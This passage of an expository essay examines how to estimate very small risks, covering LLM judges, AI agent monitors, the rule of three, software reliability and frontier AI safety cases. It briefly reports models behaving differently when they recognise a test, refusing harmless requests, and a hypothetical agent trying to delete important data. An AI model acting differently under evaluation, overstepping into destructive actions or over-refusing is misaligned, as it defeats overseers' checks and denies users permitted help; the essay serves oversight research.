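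Those few labels are hard to do without. Suppose a judge gives every answer on a new task the same score. The answers might be right 25% of the time or 75% of the time, and without labels there is no way to tell which. Whatever probability the software reports will be at least 25 points off in one of the two cases. Sixteen labels can improve a correction, but they can't confirm that it worked. Even with 1,024 labels per task, the study's formal test detected only 13% of failed corrections.

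A judge can also decline to give a verdict. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), developers choose a tolerable error rate, say 5%, and use cases with known answers to set a cut-off for the uncertainty score, above which the judge abstains. There is then a high probability that the judge errs on at most 5% of the verdicts it gives. The score does not have to be calibrated, because it is only compared with the cut-off. If it ranks cases poorly, the judge abstains more often. But the guarantee assumes that future cases come from the same source as those with known answers, and it limits the average error, not the error on the most dangerous cases.

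### Errors in the labels

All these checks depend on knowing the right verdict, which often comes from people. Suppose a judge is right on 95% of cases and says so, while the human labels are right on 90%, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

The judge then looks overconfident by nine points although it is perfectly calibrated. Someone who knows the human error rate can correct for this: (0.86 − 0.10)/0.80 = 0.95. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) generalizes the correction and shows that it requires known human error rates and independent mistakes. If people and the judge fall for the same persuasive answer, their agreement makes the judge look better than it is. The human error rate must itself be estimated, which adds another level to the regress.

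Combining several people's labels can hide the problem. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) compared judges with human raters on summaries of computer code and descriptions of changes to it. When the raters disagreed with each other, comparing the judge with their pooled label often made it appear to match or surpass humans. In such cases there may be no clear right answer.

### Monitors

A monitor has to judge long records of an agent's actions. Suvarna and colleagues tested a similar skill by having their models read logs of 32 attempts at each task and score how likely each attempt was to have succeeded. They told the models not to trust the agent's own claims. On one task, only one attempt had succeeded, but Qwen3.5-9B scored 31 of the 32 as successes. GLM-5.2 read the same logs and picked the one that had succeeded.

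Across the easier tasks, an attempt picked at random succeeded 42% of the time, and GLM-5.2's pick succeeded 65% of the time. A perfect judge's pick would have succeeded 85% of the time, so even the stronger model missed many good attempts. These figures measure how well the model ranked attempts, not whether a score of 0.9 meant a 90% chance of success.

Estimates of harm can also be too high. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's decision to refuse a request as resting on an implicit probability of harm, and notes that models often refuse harmless requests because of a word such as "kill". Such refusals do not show that the same model's low estimates of harm are safe to rely on.

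The behaviour used to test a monitor may also be unrepresentative, because an agent may act differently when it recognises a test. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little or no estimate of how that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

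Even if agents behave the same way, harm is usually much rarer in use than in a test. Suppose half the cases in a test are harmful, and of the cases the monitor rates as 90% likely to be harmful, 90% are. If one case in 1,000 is harmful in use, and the monitor responds to harmful and harmless cases as before, the odds that a case with that rating is harmful fall from 9:1 to 9:999, a chance of about 0.9%. Anyone who knows the new rate of harm can adjust the ratings for it, but estimating that rate requires enough harmful cases to count.

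## Very small probabilities, where outcomes are too few to check

If harm is rare enough, there may be no harmful cases to count. A record without harm still limits how high the rate of harm can be, but showing that the rate is very low requires a very long record.

### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, an analyst can rule out every p for which this chance is below 5%. Because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small,

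(1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05 when p > 3/n, approximately

This is the rule of three: no failures in n independent trials puts the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

| Claimed failure rate | Trials needed without a failure | Time at 1,000 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 7 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 8 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 8,200 years |

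If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. To check a guardrail's rating of one in a million, an analyst would therefore need about three million actions with that rating and no failures among them. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the check would then take about 4.7 million actions. Both limits assume that the trials resemble real use and that somebody notices every failure.

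### What testing can show about software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago, because regulators wanted critical equipment to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) consider this requirement reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

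They asked what an assessor with no prior knowledge should conclude after watching software run for t₀ hours without failing. With a prior chosen to represent ignorance, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only a 0.1% chance of running another million. Reaching even odds of a billion failure-free hours would take a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. An assessor who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million must, in effect, have believed before testing that the system would last that long.

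Finding and fixing software faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. In tests of one command and control system, the total running time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Mathematical proofs can contain errors, and they apply to a formal description of the software and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate.

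Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait 1.1 million years on average for a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000. The wait depends on how often the system receives inputs. If it received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, the wait would be 16 days, but a flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second.

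In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini looked back on the debate. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but it was now doubtful whether the simulator and the program that marks the outputs were correct, which more runs on the same simulator cannot settle. Requirements had also become stricter, from a failure probability of one in ten million per demand for the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant to one in a billion for a newer reactor design.

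Engineers drew different lessons from this. Ladkin (2005) thought it best to stop claiming very low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. Others wanted to stop using probabilities for design faults altogether. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone states it, and that a probability is the natural way to state it. They also denied having set a universal limit such as one in 10,000, since what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence.

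### When the analysis itself may be wrong

When failures are too rare to count, analysts calculate the risk from theory instead. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only if the analysis is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the analysis is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

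Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its analysis is flawed, and if it is, the risk is one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the total would hardly change if the report had put the risk at zero. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which a physicist cited probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ when discussing the safety of the Large Hadron Collider. A figure that small reflects little more than the speaker's trust in the argument.

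Ord and colleagues looked for evidence of how often careful work goes wrong. About 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers are retracted, and estimates from one statistical model suggest that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospitals get the dose wrong in 1–2% of drug administrations. These figures make a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw plausible, but they come from other kinds of work, and some flaws don't change the conclusion.

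The safety reports on an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, are a closer comparison. One fear was that the collider would create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. An influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing an error. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap. The argument relied on the survival of planets and stars through natural collisions, but observers can only find themselves on a planet that survived. After correcting for this, Tegmark and Bostrom still found a risk below one in a trillion.

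Another team, led by Busza, had put an upper limit of one in 5,000 on the risk and called this "a comfortable margin of error". According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the team changed the limit to one in 50,000 and withdrew its judgment of what was acceptable after the physicist Adrian Kent criticised the analysis.

In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Ord and colleagues chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so the cases show that experts make serious mistakes when the stakes are high, but not how often.

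The argument matters only for very small probabilities. If a report puts a risk at 10%, adding one in a million to it makes no practical difference. Doubt about an analysis can also lower a risk estimate, but an estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall.

### Stating the doubt in a safety claim

Regulators had certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two of them crashed within five months, and the Fukushima nuclear plant had also passed safety assessments. In 2024 Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, used both cases to argue that a risk assessment should state the chance that it is wrong. Suppose engineers claim that a system fails with probability at most q_L per use, and have confidence p_L in that claim. If the claim is false, they are sure only that the failure probability is at most q_H. The chance of an accident on the next use is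 then at most

p_L × q_L + (1 − p_L) × q_H

With a claim of one in a billion, 99% confidence in it, and a worst case of one in a thousand, this is

0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵

The limit is 10,000 times the claimed risk. Lowering the claimed risk to one in a trillion would barely reduce the limit, but raising confidence in the argument from 99% to 99.9% would cut it by a factor of ten. People working on the safety of a new system should therefore look for errors in the argument before trying to prove a smaller number.

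The upper limit on the failure probability falls gradually as a system is used without accidents. Bishop and colleagues give the example of engineers who are 80% confident that the failure probability is at most one in 100,000. If they can't rule out any higher probability, the limit is about 20% for the first use and one in 10,000 after 1,000 uses without an accident.

The limit falls so quickly because a very dangerous system would probably have failed by then. If the claim is false and the true failure probability is q, the contribution to the risk after n safe uses is roughly 0.2 × q(1 − q)ⁿ. A large q makes n safe uses very unlikely and a small q adds little risk, so the contribution is largest near q = 1/n, where it is about 0.07/n.

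Without any initial confidence, the rule of three would require 30,000 safe uses to put the failure rate below one in 10,000. The result therefore depends heavily on the 80% initial confidence, which is a judgment. The method also allows early uses to be dangerous, which may be acceptable when one accident is survivable but not when the first could be a global catastrophe.

### Substitutes for counting failures

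Near misses are more common than accidents, but counting them improves an estimate of accident risk only if other evidence shows what share become accidents. Suppose that in a million runs an AI agent tries 50 times to delete important data, and its monitor stops every attempt. By the rule of three, the 50 blocked attempts show only that the monitor misses fewer than about 6%, which puts the risk below about three in a million per run. The million runs without an accident give the same bound without counting near misses. Staged attempts could provide a better estimate of the monitor's miss rate. If it missed one in 1,000 of them, the estimated risk would be one in 20 million per run, assuming that real attempts resemble the staged ones.

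Near misses are better at revealing dangers that the analysis left out. *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety* (Wortman and Kee, 2022) describes an emergency shutdown at a Texas reactor in 1995 in which 3 of the 57 control rods stopped a few inches short of the bottom. Investigators traced this to fuel assemblies that had become prone to buckling, a fault nobody had foreseen. The design's safety margin was still large enough to keep the reactor shut down.

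Counts of near misses also depend on people reporting them. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that the law's limits could leave serious incidents unreported. A falling count might then mean only that companies were disclosing less.

Analysts can also test components separately and combine the results. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 cases, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Testing each safeguard takes thousands of trials instead of millions. But if the second fails in 5% of the cases where the first fails, the combined rate is one in 20,000. Littlewood and Strigini explain that independence is unlikely even when the safeguards are programs written by separate teams, because some inputs are harder than others. In experiments, separately written programs were more reliable together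 than alone, but much less reliable than independence would imply. Butler and Finelli add that no feasible experiment can confirm independence at such low failure rates, because it would have to observe the joint failures.

*Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how to avoid part of this problem by making the second of two safeguards so simple that it may contain no faults. A hard input can make a faulty program fail, but it doesn't affect whether the program has a fault, so the chance that both safeguards fail is at most the first one's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the second is imperfect. If each is one in 1,000, the limit is one in a million. This assumes that an assessor can justify the probability of imperfection, which is hard for a short program and probably infeasible for a large neural network.

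The record of similar assessments is another source of evidence. If a method has produced a safe system all n times it was used, Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that the next one will be unsafe. Even 100 successes leave a chance of about 1%. The calculation assumes that the new system is comparable to the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no measure of similarity between software projects that could test this. It also assumes that someone knows which earlier assessments were right, but an assessment that wrongly claimed a probability of one in a million may look successful for decades.

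Conservative bounds are meant to work without a complete prior. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), an assessor states only a few beliefs, such as 80% confidence in a certain failure rate. The method then uses the evidence to update every prior that fits those beliefs, and reports the worst result. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends this to tests that may depend on one another.

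*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when test results may depend on one another, a cautious assessor with certain initial beliefs eventually becomes less confident as successful tests accumulate. A very long run of successes may be better explained by nearly identical tests of a system slightly worse than required than by a good system. Conservative methods remove the need to guess a whole distribution, but the few beliefs they still require have to be right, as does the prior probability of the true theory in the cautious Bayesian guardrail.

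### How safety cases for frontier AI express confidence

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to bring all such evidence together in safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Typically the developer writes it, an independent party reviews it, and a board or regulator uses it to make a decision.

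The main claim of a safety case usually has a yes-or-no form, such as "Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to attach a probability to one part of such a case, the claim that a developer could take a model offline within seven days of a new type of AI-enabled cyberattack. This claim depended on three others, about detecting the attack, revising the safety case and shutting the model down. It also depended on four linking assumptions, including that there would be no delay between the steps.

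If the seven parts are independent, the overall confidence is their product. For 95% overall, each part needs

0.95^(1/7) = 99.3%

Adding up the doubts instead gives a lower limit on overall confidence that holds even if the parts are related, and it leads to nearly the same requirement. Barrett and colleagues also tried less demanding figures, including 60%, 90% and 80% for the evidence behind the three claims. The overall confidence was then 20% by multiplication and zero by adding doubts. A full safety case has many more parts. To keep the summed doubt in 100 claims below one in a million, the average doubt per claim would have to be below one in 100 million, and nobody has a record that could show such judgments to be calibrated.

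Safety engineers have long distrusted these calculations. Barrett and colleagues cite a review by Graydon and Holloway, who found that proponents usually illustrated their methods with examples instead of testing them, and that some methods gave implausible results. In interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed the method Barrett and colleagues used, reply that it applies only to arguments that have already passed a logical check, and that it errs on the side of caution. But they also advise against relying on the absolute numbers, and recommend using them to compare arguments or find weak points. This advice seems right, so the 95% cannot serve as p_L in the formula from Bishop and colleagues without further evidence.

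To make the estimates for individual claims less subjective, Barrett and colleagues had language models act as a panel of experts. This makes the numbers easier to reproduce but doesn't make them calibrated. Several of the models tested in 2026 were badly overconfident about much simpler questions.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticize safety cases for frontier AI more broadly. They find that most concentrate on the moment of release and argue that the developer found no serious problem. This risks "paper safety", in which a document confirms a decision already made. In aviation, they write, an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. They want AI developers to identify hazards from the start, reduce each one, and name a person who accepts the remaining risk.

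Earlier proposals partly address this criticism. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that one could be adapted to decisions about training, and that others discuss monitoring after release. They also report that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to the safety case format itself, arguing that it harms clear thinking and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that a proper safety case consists largely of gathering evidence about risk throughout development.

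Readers may also not fully understand a well-argued document, especially if an AI system helped to write it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that decision-makers show they can explain, challenge and revise the argument. They devised tests for this but have not yet tried them on decision-makers.

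Pressure to quantify these risks is nevertheless growing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises company safety frameworks for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds and independent audits. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models a scheme in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In its main scenario, the scheme lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, but both figures are judgments taken from another group's worked example. A legal cap would give assessors' estimates legal consequences, so companies would have a reason to prefer assessors whose estimates are low.

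### Whether the chance of a flaw is only a guess

One objection is that the chance of a flawed analysis is itself a guess, and so is the risk if the analysis is flawed. In the calculation by Ord and colleagues, two invented figures of one in a thousand determine almost the whole answer. Wortman and Kee argue, more precisely, that a probability can describe only events that the modeller's information covers, which by definition excludes an undiscovered type of failure. They would have engineers rely on safety margins and several layers of protection, as the Texas reactor did, instead of estimating the probability of unknown failures.

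Ord and colleagues agree that accurate values usually can't be obtained, but reply that rough ones are enough to show whether a reported figure is believable. The table gives the extra risk for a range of guesses.

| Chance that the analysis is flawed | Risk if flawed: 1 in 100 | Risk if flawed: 1 in 10,000 | Risk if flawed: 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million |
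| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 billion |

The guesses differ by a factor of a million, so the method can't give a precise estimate of the risk. But a report of one in a billion is accurate to within a factor of two in only two of the nine combinations. Both assume that the danger is remote even if the analysis is wrong, which needs a separate argument. Leaving out the extra term is also a guess, because it treats the term as zero.

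The estimate should rise even if this reasoning is probably wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and the report's one in a billion should stand, and a 10% chance that one in a million is right. The combined estimate is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still 100 times the reported figure.

A critic could object that this reasoning applies even to dropping a pencil, since nobody can completely rule out that doing so will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. This answer works for pencils because nobody can describe a mechanism. It helps less with a new technology, where people can describe mechanisms but disagree by many orders of magnitude about how likely they are.

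Wortman and Kee are right that nobody can calculate the probability of one particular undiscovered fault, but people can count how often assessments of a given kind have turned out to be wrong. Bishop and colleagues therefore ask companies and regulators to study how often safety claims have failed and by how much. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was keeping even a simpler record of how often a "proved" property of software turns out to be false.

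Until such records exist, a second argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions may help more than a better guess. The 2008 safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments. It argued that any black holes would evaporate, that stable ones would probably not lose their electric charge, and that if both arguments failed, the long lives of certain dense stars showed that dangerous ones do not form. If two independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But the same physicists often write all the arguments, and no experiment can test whether the flaws in those arguments are independent.
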